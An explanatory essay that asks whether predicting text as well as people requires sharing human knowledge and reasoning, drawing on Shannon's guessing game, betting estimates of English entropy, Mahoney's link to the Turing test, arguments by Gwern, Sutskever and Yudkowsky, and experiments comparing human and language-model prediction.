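# Does predicting text as well as people do require human knowledge and reasoning?

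## What does it mean to predict text as well as a person?

People use knowledge and reasoning to guess how a text will continue. Most readers who see "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; therefore Socrates is" will supply "mortal", because they know what the words mean and can see what the two premises imply. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, and a good one will also rank "mortal" among the most likely. Some researchers argue that a program that predicts text as well as people do must have the knowledge that people have and reason the way they do, because otherwise its predictions would not be good enough. Whether they are right depends on what "as well as people" and "the same knowledge and reasoning" mean, and each phrase has several meanings.

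### How a language model predicts, and how to score it

A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them. At each point in a text, the model uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. After "therefore Socrates is", it might give 1/2 to "mortal", 1/8 to "a", and tiny amounts to thousands of other tokens, most of which don't fit. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a sentence or a book, so a program that predicts the next token also assigns a probability to every possible text.

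The usual score is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to whatever came next. If the model gave "mortal" a probability of 1/2 and the text continues with "mortal", the penalty is 1 bit. At 1/8 it would be 3 bits. The penalty is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1 and infinite if it gave that token a probability of 0, so log loss heavily penalizes false certainty. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the average log loss. An average of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8, the same score a predictor would get by always giving the right token and seven others a probability of 1/8 each.

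A cruder measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the predictor's single best guess is right. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, note that it is fairly easy to measure but ignores the rest of the predictor's probability distribution. Top-1 accuracy and log loss can also reward different behaviour. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, give the example of a coin that favours heads. A predictor should put all its probability on heads every time if it aims to be right as often as possible, but should state the coin's real odds if it aims for the lowest log loss. So a predictor that beats people on one measure may not beat them on the other.

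Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because writers have choices. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, set out the standard identity:

average log loss = entropy of the text + gap between true and predicted probabilities

The entropy is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows exactly how often people write each continuation in each context. The gap between a predictor's average loss and the entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is never negative, and it is zero only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Suppose writers continue some phrase with "mortal" three times in four and "human" one time in four. The entropy is about 0.81 bits, while a predictor that gives each word a probability of 1/2 averages a loss of 1 bit. The extra 0.19 bits come from its error.

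Nobody knows the entropy of English, because nobody has the true probabilities. For recent web text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a figure of about 0.46 bits per byte (roughly one character), within a range of 0.38 to 0.48. A model's score alone therefore doesn't show how far it is from the best possible score. Good calibration doesn't show this either. A calibrated predictor's 70 per cent forecasts come true 70 per cent of the time, but a predictor can achieve that while ignoring the context, if it always gives each token its overall frequency in the language. It would give "mortal" the same tiny probability after the premises about Socrates as after "please pass the".

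### Guessing games and bets

We can't read a person's probabilities directly, so Claude Shannon used a guessing game in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He reasoned that anyone who speaks a language has an enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics, and that guessing would reveal it. In the simple version, a subject guesses the next character of an unfamiliar passage from 27 symbols (the letters and the space), learns the right answer, and moves on to the next. In one run, the subject guessed 89 of 129 correctly, or 69 per cent. The errors came mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where Shannon observed that the line of thought has more room to branch.

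In the fuller version, the subject keeps guessing until the letter is right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. Out of 102 symbols, one subject guessed 79 on the first try and 8 on the second, and needed more than five guesses for another 8. Shannon then used samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson to test how much the preceding text helps. With no preceding text, the best first guess is a space, which is right 18 per cent of the time. The subject's first guess was right 60 times in 100 with 14 letters known, and 80 times in 100 with 100 letters known.

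The numbers of guesses carry the same information as the text. Shannon imagined an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order and could turn the numbers back into the original passage. But a tally of how often each number occurs is weaker evidence. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, explain that a right guess shows which letter the subject thinks is most likely, but not how much more likely it is than the others.

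Suppose a guesser gets 80 per cent of letters right on the first try and the other 20 per cent on the second. If every letter were an 80–20 choice between two candidates, the entropy would be 0.72 bits per letter. If 60 per cent of the letters were certain and the other 40 per cent were even choices between two candidates, the guesser's results would be the same, but the entropy would be only 0.4 bits per letter.

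Shannon's bounds are these two extremes, worked out for the whole alphabet. Write q₁ for the share of letters found on the first guess, q₂ for the second, and so on up to q₂₇. Then

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The upper bound treats every position in the text as equally uncertain. The lower bound treats each position as a choice among some number of equally likely letters. With the 100 preceding letters known, the data gave a lower bound of 0.6 bits per character and an upper bound of 1.3. Apart from sampling error, the upper bound holds for any guesser. The lower bound is proved only for an ideal guesser, who always names letters in their true order of probability, and Shannon had only rough calculations to suggest that it also held for human guessers.

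Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, replaced the guesses with bets. The subject divides a stake among the 27 symbols and receives 27 times whatever was on the right one. If the capital starts at 1 and stands at S after n letters, the score is

bits per character = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S

Someone who knows nothing and spreads the money evenly ends up where they started and scores 4.75 bits. Someone who always has half the money on the right letter multiplies their capital by 13.5 at every step and scores 1 bit. The best long-run strategy is to bet in proportion to the probabilities, so the bets express the subject's probabilities and the score is the subject's log loss. By the identity above, the score equals the entropy plus a gap, so it can only overestimate the entropy.

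Twelve subjects bet on 75 letters from the same Jefferson biography. The textbook *Elements of Information Theory* gives the result as 1.34 bits per character, which Cover and King round to 1.3 in their summary. Individual results ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits, according to Teahan and Cleary. A weighted combination of everyone's bets gave 1.25 bits.

Betting comes much closer to a real human score than guessing does, but it also tests skill at betting. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2009), thinks the betting figure is too high because people overrate unlikely events. His own simulations of Shannon's game put the entropy near 1 bit. If he is right, a machine with no better grasp of English could beat the human bettors partly by handling odds better.

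These old numbers are also hard to compare with a modern model's score because the units and the amount of context differ. Modern models predict tokens, and as Shlegeris and colleagues point out, nobody can quickly state probabilities for 50,000 of them, so newer experiments have to estimate human perplexity indirectly. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) had language models play Shannon's game with different lengths of context. At 100 characters the models' loss was within Shannon's bounds, but on web text it was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters, or several pages, so a human score measured with 100 letters of context shouldn't be treated as the score of someone who has read most of a chapter.

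### Three standards of "as well as a person"

The weakest standard, and the easiest to test, is that the machine's mean score over some body of text is at least as good as a person's. This standard doesn't specify which person. A machine at 1.5 bits per character on Cover and King's passage would have scored better than some of their subjects and worse than others. An average also doesn't show where the score came from. A machine might match a person's average by predicting stock phrases and spelling better than the person does and arguments worse.

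Parity on every text means that the machine predicts each text at least as well as a person does, including rare and difficult ones. Syllogisms about Socrates make up a tiny share of what people write, so a machine that failed at all of them would have almost the same average score, but it would not meet this standard. Nobody can test every text, so evidence for this kind of parity always comes from a sample and a guess about which texts the machine is likely to predict badly.

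A still stricter standard is a perfect match, in which the machine's probability for each continuation equals the true frequency with which people write it, so the gap in the identity is zero. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Mahoney writes this as M = L, where M is the machine's distribution and L is the human one. In his later essay, he argues that such a machine could take any question, compute the probability of each answer, and choose its reply according to those probabilities, so its replies would have the same distribution as a person's. The argument assumes that people share one distribution, but Mahoney thinks variation among them would only make the machine's task easier, because a judge would attribute small differences to individuality.

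No person meets the standard of a perfect match, because nobody knows the exact probability of a stranger's next word. The standard also doesn't measure good reasoning. If one writer in fifty draws the wrong conclusion from a pair of premises, a perfectly matched machine assigns that conclusion a probability of 1/50.

People are bad at predicting text even though they write it. Mahoney argues that humans must implicitly know the probabilities, because their speech and writing follow them by definition. But this seems to overlook that the frequencies come from everyone's writing combined, and a person who contributes to them needn't be able to report them or anticipate what others will write. Shlegeris and colleagues call writing coherently and predicting the next token "very different" tasks. A writer has to find one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible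 ones, including features that don't affect whether the text reads well. Good prediction doesn't guarantee good writing either. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a small loss gives little control over the text that a model generates.

The models people now use have also gone through post-training, which comes after training on text prediction and uses examples of good answers or rewards to change what the model produces. Wagner and Abend describe this as a shift from estimating how often people write each continuation to giving the best response. A chatbot's success at a reasoning task therefore can't by itself show what text prediction alone achieves.

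### Three readings of "sharing" knowledge and reasoning

In the weakest sense, a machine shares human knowledge and reasoning if it gives the same answers as a person, such as continuing the Socrates sentence with "mortal". Equal scores don't establish even this, because two guessers can each get 80 out of 100 letters right but miss different ones.

A stronger reading requires the machine to have the same information as a person. It must hold, in some usable form, what the answer depends on: that men die, that Socrates was a man, and that what is true of all men is true of each. That form could be quite unlike anything in a brain. A natural check is to test the same facts in another context, for instance by having the machine continue a story in which Socrates drinks poison.

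The strongest reading requires the machine to get from the premises to the conclusion by the same steps a person takes. But people do this in more than one way. A philosophy student may finish the Socrates sentence from memory, having seen it in a dozen textbooks, while someone new to it works it out.

Shannon's twin shows how much these readings can differ. The twin only had to respond as the subject did, and Shannon saw that a list could replace the twin. He could ask the subject in advance for a guess after every possible run of preceding letters, up to some length, and write the guesses down. The list would give all the subject's answers, but the subject did not arrive at them by looking them up.

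## Why might good prediction require knowledge and reasoning?

The usual argument that a good enough predictor must share human knowledge and reasoning has four steps:

1. What people write often depends on facts about the world and on inferences from what they have already written.
2. A predictor that lacks those facts, or can't draw those inferences, loses bits wherever the next word depends on them.
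3. So a predictor that never does worse than a person must have whatever those places require.
4. Having whatever those places require is sharing human knowledge and reasoning.

Hardly anyone would deny step 1. *BOW* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason about the next word, uses the example of a narrator whose mother gives them a pair of socks and a swimsuit. Later, the text reads "This winter, to stay warm, I put on a pair of". Grammar is enough to predict "of" after "pair", but to predict "socks", a reader has to remember the presents and know which of them keeps people warm.

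Step 2 puts a price on missing that inference. Say one predictor makes the connection and gives "socks" a probability of 1/2, while another knows only which clothes come in pairs and gives it 1/16. They lose 1 bit and 4 bits, so the inference is worth 3 bits. *RLP* (2025) describes a training method that uses this difference as a reward. The model writes a short thought before it predicts a word, and earns

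reward = log₂ P(word | text and thought) − log₂ P(word | text)

where the second probability comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the word without a thought.

It's less clear how much reasoning helps predict real text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write out its reasoning before predicting tokens in competition mathematics. On the hardest tokens, its top-1 accuracy was 23.8 per cent, against 20.4 per cent for the original model, which predicted them directly. When the original model wrote out its reasoning without the extra training, it got only 1.4 per cent right. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) compared this method with a newer one and found that the earlier method didn't substantially outperform the base model. But these experiments measure only the benefit of writing the reasoning down. A model that answers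 directly may already do some inference in the computation behind each token, so a small gain doesn't show that reasoning helps little.

A predictor can also avoid the loss without making the inference, because "socks" is more likely near "winter" and "warm" whatever the narrator's mother gave them. In his 1999 paper, Mahoney scrambled a Thomas Hardy novel by swapping words or phrases, then ran compression programs (which save space by predicting the text) on the results. The better programs made more use of the grammar and sense that the scrambling destroyed. Yet Mahoney points out in his later essay that common programs of this type don't model anything above the level of the word. They benefited somewhat from the text's meaning just by tracking which words tend to follow which.

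Step 3 therefore requires the machine to predict as well as people on every text, because a shortcut that works in the passage about socks will fail in one where the mother gave gloves and a swimsuit. Even then, the machine needs only the knowledge and reasoning that people manage to use when they predict, so it can guess badly where people do.

Step 4 depends on what "sharing" means. If it means giving the same answers, the step needs little further argument. If it means having the same information, the step is plausible, because a machine that predicts well wherever a text depends on socks being warm presumably holds that fact in some form. But it doesn't follow that the machine reasons the way a person does, since a big enough lookup table could store all the same probabilities.

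### From prediction to Turing's test

Mahoney's derivation replaces "never does worse than a person" with the stricter standard of a perfect match, and reaches a conclusion that a judge could check. In the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Imagine a machine that can compute P(s), the probability that people would produce the string s, for every possible s. Let q be the conversation so far, ending in the judge's question, and let a be a possible answer. Then

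P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

where qa is the conversation followed by the answer. If one conversation in a million starts with "What colour are roses?" and six in ten million start with that question followed by "Red", the ratio is 0.6, and the machine should say "Red" six times in ten. Because q can contain everything that anyone has said so far, the same formula gives every later reply too. The machine's answers then have exactly the same distribution as a person's, so the judge can't do better than chance.

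Mahoney assumes that the judge and the human contestant share a single distribution P, and so would answer any question alike. Mahoney also assumes that the judge can use P to evaluate messages. For example, a judge who would write "recognize speech" rather than "reckon eyes peach" must also notice that the second phrase is odd when somebody else writes it. Mahoney thinks that dropping either assumption helps the machine. If people vary, the machine can be slightly odd and still pass as human. If the judge doesn't notice answers that they would rarely give themselves, those answers won't give the machine away.

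This seems right if the match is perfect. The machine can stay consistent even though people differ, because each reply depends on the earlier ones. Once it has said that it grew up in Leeds, the formula gives higher probability to answers that someone from Leeds would give. But P has to describe the right kind of conversation. On an exam paper, the text after a question is usually the next question, so a machine with perfect probabilities for exam papers would usually respond to a question with another question.

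In the 1999 version, Mahoney shows that a machine can win without a perfect match. Besides the human distribution L and the machine's M, he introduces J, the distribution of replies that the judge expects from a human. The judge's average surprise at replies drawn from a distribution R is

H_J(R) = −Σ R(x) log₂ J(x)

and the machine wins if H_J(M) is lower than H_J(L). Say people answer the question about roses with "red" three times in four and "white" one time in four, and the judge expects exactly that. The human's answers surprise the judge by 0.81 bits on average. A machine that always answers "red" causes only 0.42 bits of surprise, so it seems more human than the human. As a predictor, the same machine would be hopeless, because it gives "white" a probability of zero and would take an infinite penalty the first time somebody wrote it. Mahoney concludes that optimal text compression,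 which requires M = L, is a harder problem than Turing's test.

When he wrote his later essay in 2009, no machine could pass the test. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* (2026) reports a study in which judges chatted with a person and a model. When researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Without the persona, they picked it far less often.

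But this is weak evidence about knowledge and reasoning. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that such tests involve only a few minutes of text with a stranger. In an earlier test of GPT-4, the judges' reasons for their verdicts mainly concerned linguistic style (35 per cent) and social or emotional traits (27 per cent) rather than intelligence. GPT-4.5 had also gone through post-training, which is further training after a model has learned to predict text.

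A very good prediction score would not have guaranteed passing the Turing test either. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) describes a model that mixes a very good distribution with a terrible one in the proportions 1 to 99. Similarly, a machine could choose at the start of each conversation either to answer perfectly, with probability 1/100, or to talk gibberish. It would give any human conversation at least 1/100 of the probability that a perfect machine gives it, so it would lose at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, however long the conversation lasts. Over 2,000 characters, that is about 0.003 bits per character, yet 99 judges in 100 would immediately recognize it as a machine. Mahoney's conclusion therefore requires a perfect match, or something close to it at every reply.

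Even if a machine's predictions matched people's perfectly, the derivation establishes only that it would give the same answers. Mahoney thinks that answering "What are roses?" seems to require the same real-world knowledge as filling the gap in "Roses are ___", which is plausible. But his mathematics takes the probabilities P as given, and would apply to any machine that could compute them by any method.

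### What a model learns as its loss falls

The derivation does not explain how a program could acquire such knowledge from text. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern addresses this in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay on OpenAI's model GPT-3. Gwern argues that people constantly produce text that relies on logic, causality and history, and that a model has to learn all of these to reach the lowest possible loss. The model learns the easy regularities first, and once it has learned them, it can reduce its loss further only by learning the hard ones.

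| Loss in bits per character | What the model has learned by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; it treats all 256 possible bytes as equally likely |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces come |
| 3–4 | Which words exist, punctuation, plurals |
| Under 3 | Which words go together, so that "Jefferson" makes "Washington" more likely |
| About 2 | Some word order and grammar, as in "Jefferson was President after Washington" |
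| 1–2 | Pronouns and genres, well enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 (Gwern's figure for people) | The facts, causes and reasoning that long passages depend on |

The numbers are only illustrative, and Gwern based them on watching small networks learn to predict characters. But the order is plausible. Scheibner and colleagues similarly found that models learned long-range structure only gradually during training.

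Each row of the table lists something harder to learn than the row before, and learning it saves fewer bits. A model that has mastered spelling and grammar may still write that ice cream put in a freezer will melt, or call somebody alive and then refer to them as dead ten sentences later. Always choosing the right pronoun saves less than 0.02 bits per character, and Gwern estimates that avoiding these rarer mistakes saves less than ten-thousandths of a bit. Yet avoiding them takes most of what people mean by intelligence, which is why Gwern says that "the last bits are deepest". He compares this to human life, where nearly everyone can pick up a mug of tea without dropping it, and people differ mostly in rare choices, one of which can send them to prison.

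Gwern argues that a model learns to reason instead of memorising more and more text because memorising eventually takes too much space. A network could probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so early in training it may memorise sums instead of learning to add. But the internet contains far too many sums to store, and after enough of them the simplest way to predict them all is to add. This is a good reason to think that a very accurate predictor of limited size has the same information as people, at least about arithmetic. It doesn't show that the predictor adds the way people do, by carrying digits from right to left.

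The account is weakest in its human figure of 0.7 bits. Cover and King's bettors scored about 1.3 on text without capitals or punctuation, which Mahoney estimates would add about 0.25. The 0.7 figure is close to Shannon's lower bound, which nobody has actually scored. If people score 1.3 or worse, a model could match their average while, according to the table, it still sounds human for only a few sentences. Reaching the human average then wouldn't require the deepest bits, which would lie below it. Gwern admits that human scores are hard to find, and his guess that GPT-3 made about twice as much error as a person is based on very few comparisons.

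Gwern had other doubts about the thesis. He calls it "logically impeccable" but says he used to find it unconvincing because it felt like a magic trick. Other methods are intelligent in theory but useless in practice, such as the ideal agent of the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, whose behaviour no computer can calculate exactly. He worried that subtle things like logical reasoning might affect text so slightly that a model would need more text than exists to learn them. The model might also be too small, have the wrong design, or never get past learning surface facts. He changed his mind because GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

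His doubts are about whether training will get a model to human level, not about whether a model at that level would have to reason. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows why those doubts were reasonable. The researchers trained small models from scratch on parity, the task of determining whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. Parity is hard to learn because seeing 49 of 50 digits gives no clue to the answer. When few of the training texts showed the working, models trained to predict the next token stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy, no better than chance. Their accuracy rose as soon as the researchers began to reward correct final answers. So prediction training can fail to find a rule even when that rule governs every answer in the text. The models that failed to learn parity also predicted the answers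 badly, as we would expect from step 2.

### Modelling whatever produced the text

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the best-known version of the argument. In an interview with Spencer Greenberg (2022), *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, he asks listeners to imagine the last page of a mystery novel, where the detective is about to name the criminal. A system that has followed the plot closely might narrow the name down to two or three suspects, and Sutskever thinks it couldn't do that without going deep into the meaning of the novel. Encoding the name takes 3 bits if there are eight equally likely suspects, but 1 bit if the clues narrow them to two equally likely ones.

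The example is persuasive because the answer depends on the whole book and the book is new, so the system can't have memorised the name. But plenty of human readers don't guess the murderer. To match them, a machine has to follow the plot about as well as an ordinary reader, but it doesn't have to solve the case. Sutskever is talking about a system that predicts "really, really well", which is a higher standard than predicting as well as people do. He also calls understanding a nebulous concept and says one attraction of prediction is that researchers can measure it.

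In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that predicting a token well enough means understanding the reality that led to it. When people wrote the text, that reality includes their thoughts, feelings and ideas. He concluded that a model trained to predict text could even surpass human performance. If it has learned what makes people behave as they do, then when asked what a person of far greater insight and ability would do, it might extrapolate to the answer even though no such person exists.

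*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, applies the same idea to a physics professor. A student asks a question, the professor thinks in silence, then replies, and a transcript of the reply ends up on the internet. To predict a novel answer the first time it appears, a model has to predict how the professor will understand the question and what their knowledge of physics implies. According to the page, such a model must be able to reason about new physics at least as well as the professor. This holds for a model that confidently predicts the substance of the answer. A fellow student would predict the answer much less well, and a machine could match that student's score while knowing only as much physics as the student.

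New Savanna's *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024), a blog post, objects that Sutskever conflates the world with people's ideas about it. Text is the product of both, and a model trained on it may learn how people conceive of the world without any access to the world itself. This is a fair criticism of the phrase "underlying reality", since a model that predicts flat-earthers well has to represent their false beliefs. But it barely weakens the claim that good predictors share human knowledge, because that claim only requires them to share people's conception of the world. People also get much of their own knowledge from words. Mahoney points out that a blind person can know that the sky is blue from being told. He thinks that some abilities, such as swimming, can only come from experience, but that no verbal test could detect whether someone has them.

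A harder problem is that writers leave out most of their thinking. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes web text as the compressed result of a much longer thought process, and tests how much the missing part matters. The researchers continued training a language model with 1.1 billion parameters on a limited supply of mathematical web pages. Trained on the pages alone, it solved 5.7 per cent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. It solved 25.4 per cent when another model, GPT-4o-mini, had filled in the background knowledge and steps that the writers had probably relied on, and 19.4 per cent when GPT-4o-mini had only paraphrased the pages in a step-by-step style.

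Sutskever's argument implies that a sufficiently good predictor would reconstruct these hidden thoughts. In this experiment, a small model with limited data mostly failed to reconstruct them from the raw pages. Some of the gain probably came from the stronger model's knowledge of mathematics. But when Ruan and colleagues had a small model write the missing thoughts itself and train on them, it also improved over at least three rounds. The thoughts seem to be recoverable from the text, although ordinary prediction training recovers them inefficiently.

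Sutskever has since become more cautious. In his second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he still described the training text as "the whole world as projected by people onto text", but said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. In his view, a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and wouldn't make the mistakes that AI systems make. He thinks it is hard to tell how a model relies on its training data, and that any given mistake might come from a chance gap in that data. If so, a model's high average score would be little evidence of how well it predicts texts that fall in the gaps.

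### Is predicting people harder than being one?

AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further than Sutskever. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting human text is harder than being a human, so what a model could learn from the text isn't limited by the abilities of the people who wrote it.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line contains the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a predictor sees the product first and has to factor it. Given 8,633, it must find 89 and 97. For primes of several hundred digits, no known method would be fast enough on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to succeed at this, but he uses the example to show that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it.

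More ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which perhaps nobody could have predicted. A writer may spend an hour on a rap battle or several days on an essay, while a model has to predict each word within the number of computation steps its layers allow. People make errors without trying, but predicting which error a particular person will make requires knowing that person very well. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays a character's mistakes without being prone to them herself.

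He also thinks it would be surprising if the models ended up thinking the way humans do, because their task is different from being human, and harder. So although his examples support the idea that excellent prediction takes a great deal of knowledge and reasoning, he rejects the strongest reading of step 4.

In a reply to the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees that in the limit a model would become much smarter than people and think very differently from them. But he doubts that we can infer much about actual models from the difficulty of perfect prediction, since their predictions are nowhere near perfect. He imagines a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players see an encrypted copy of their opponent's move before choosing their own. To play optimally, they would have to break the encryption, which in a sense is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But winning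 a third of the time isn't impressive, because a player can do that by choosing moves at random.

Christiano also suggests that models may get much of their ability by copying people. A model could predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it could predict what a person would write while thinking through the story step by step, and then use the conclusion. If the second method works better, the model must have learned useful steps from people, and those steps lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do when people take them.

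Dong and colleagues made a similar comparison on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Their original model got 48.4 per cent right when it predicted the answer directly and 68.9 per cent when it reasoned in words first. That fits Christiano's suggestion, but the model had been post-trained on examples of reasoning, so it hadn't learned all its steps from predicting ordinary text. The same model did very badly when it reasoned in words about the next token of a mathematics text, which suggests that the steps people write down are better for answering questions than for predicting text.

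Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objects to the comparison between the two tasks. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he argues that human brains also work partly by predicting what the senses will report, and that this task has no upper limit either. A friend of his analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider, which required a human brain to predict the combined results of a vast number of particle collisions. In his view, people and language models differ in the data they try to predict, how they are built, and how much computation they can use. No system with limited resources would use them to factor huge numbers or predict somebody's random slips. But going through the same faulty process that produced a systematic error may well be the way to predict it with the least computation. Limited resources can therefore push a model towards human ways of thinking in some cases and away from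 them in others.

Later commenters on the post accused Yudkowsky of switching between a bold claim, that the models' task is harder than being a human, and a modest one, that human ability isn't enough to perform the task perfectly. He has said he intended the modest claim. He was answering people who think a program trained on human text can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it.

Yudkowsky is right if his claim is read modestly. Lower loss is always better until a model reaches the true probabilities, and reaching the writers' own level of ability does not change this. A machine that matched those probabilities perfectly, as in Mahoney's derivation, would have to factor the products in Yudkowsky's list, even though in a conversation with a judge it would say "I don't know" as often as a person does.

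But a machine can predict as well as people do without factoring large numbers or foreseeing a stranger's slips, because people can't do those things either. To match people on every text, the machine would still have to handle the socks, the freezer and the plot of the mystery novel as well as they do, which is a strong reason to expect it to have much of the same information. The difficulty of the task can't show whether the machine would use that information as people do. As Christiano says, that is an empirical question.

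## Do people or machines predict ordinary text better?

Machines predict ordinary text better than people do, and quite small models had overtaken people before anyone carefully compared the two. Shlegeris and colleagues, who released their results in 2022 and formally published them in 2024, knew of no earlier study that tested people and modern language models on the same ordinary web text.

Sixty people played the simple version of Shannon's guessing game on a website, guessing tokens instead of letters in random web passages. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29 per cent right on average. On the same text, GPT-3 got 56 per cent right. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-Neo-125M has less than a thousandth as many and still beat every player.

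The players were new to the game, while the models had been trained only to predict text. Practice didn't help the players much. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took them about five hours, and they still scored between 26 and 32 per cent. Five hours is very little compared with a model's training, so this shows only that people don't learn the skill quickly.

Tokens are also an awkward unit for people, who don't normally think about where a word might break in two. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62 per cent of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell how much the awkward units had contributed to the gap, because the same filter removes many rare names, and models estimate how often rare names turn up far better than people do. Memorisation of the passages is unlikely to explain the models' advantage, because the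 GPT-Neo models were about equally accurate on text they had trained on and text they hadn't.

### Estimating a person's perplexity

The researchers also tried to estimate human perplexity. They showed 54 people passages of up to 120 tokens, each followed by two candidates for the next token. One was the real next token and the other came from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Participants said how likely each candidate was to be the real one. An answer of 80 per cent for one candidate meant that the participant thought it was four times as likely as the other.

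Ratios like this are enough to recover a probability, because all the probabilities must add up to 1. If y is the real token and h(x) is the person's probability for any token x, then

1 / h(y) = Σ h(x) / h(y)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only "mortal", "a" and "dead" could follow "therefore Socrates is", and that someone thinks "mortal" is twice as likely as "a" and four times as likely as "dead". The ratios add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75, so that person's probability for "mortal" is 1/1.75, or 0.57.

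With a real vocabulary this would take about 50,000 questions for every context. The researchers instead drew a few alternatives from GPT-2 small, which mostly proposes likely tokens, and used

1 / h(y) ≈ average of [h(x) / h(y)] / g(x)

where g(x) is the probability that GPT-2 proposes x. Dividing by g(x) stops the tokens that GPT-2 proposes often from counting too much. Players might also have tried to spot which token a machine had written, so the researchers designed a scoring rule under which a player does best by giving their own ratio, whatever they believe about GPT-2.

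People did worse than GPT-2 small on this measure too. Using so few alternatives makes a predictor look better than it is, so this error can't explain why people did badly.

Other weaknesses in the test do count against people. Players had to express hunches as odds, and some found the scoring hard to understand. Shlegeris and colleagues think the high human perplexity probably reflects poor calibration as well as a poor grasp of the language. Players also had only eleven possible answers, from 1 to 99 per cent, so someone who was certain that a token was impossible could rate it only 99 times less likely than the real one. If they did this for all 50,000 tokens, the ratios would add up to about 500, and the formula would give them a probability of about 1/500 for a word they were sure of. The actual effect must have been much smaller, because each context had only about ten alternatives,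 most of them plausible, but its size is unknown.

There were also only 120 contexts, and the calculation treats all the players as if they shared one set of probabilities. The result held when the researchers dropped random halves of the players or kept only whole words. Still, it isn't an exact human score, and the researchers claim only reasonable evidence that human perplexity is high. The simpler guessing game is better evidence that people predict text less well than machines.

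### One listener against fifty

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, avoided the problem with tokens by asking people to guess whole words. Fifty people guessed each word in the transcript of a half-hour podcast, which was a little over 5,000 words long. The average person was right 28 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for always guessing "the".

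Shlegeris and colleagues compare that 28 per cent for a typical listener with 36 per cent for GPT-2. But the fifty listeners' most common guess was right for about 37 per cent of the words, so as a group they did about as well as GPT-2. The group and GPT-2 were both right on 27.6 per cent of the words, only the group on 9.2 per cent, and only GPT-2 on 8.4 per cent, so GPT-2 missed about a quarter of the words that the group got right.

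The people were at a disadvantage here too, because they saw only the last ten words on the screen, while GPT-2 could use up to 1,024 tokens. Most of them had listened to the earlier parts of the story, but with equal context, the crowd might have won. But GPT-2 is small by later standards, and Shlegeris and colleagues think it very unlikely that even the best human players could beat much larger models.

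### Where the older belief came from

Until then, many people assumed that humans predicted text much better than language models. In 2020, for example, Gwern guessed that GPT-3 made about twice as much error as a person. In a commonly cited presentation from the same year, Steve Omohundro put human perplexity at about 12 per word and GPT-3's at 20.5.

These two numbers came from different collections of text, but Shlegeris and colleagues found a much worse problem with the human number. It comes from a 2017 paper by Shen and colleagues, who asked people to rate sentences on a scale from "clearly inhuman" to "clearly human". They plotted the ratings of several language models' sentences against the models' perplexities, fitted a curve, and extended it far beyond the best model to where human writing would lie. Nobody in the experiment predicted any words, so the estimate relies on the assumption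 that whoever writes the most human-sounding sentences also predicts text best, which is what is in dispute.

OpenAI also reported a human perplexity of 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from its broad context. It cited no source, and Shlegeris and colleagues suspect the figure was an educated guess. Even if the figure is right, LAMBADA tests only words chosen because people could guess them after reading the rest of the passage, and most words in ordinary text aren't like that.

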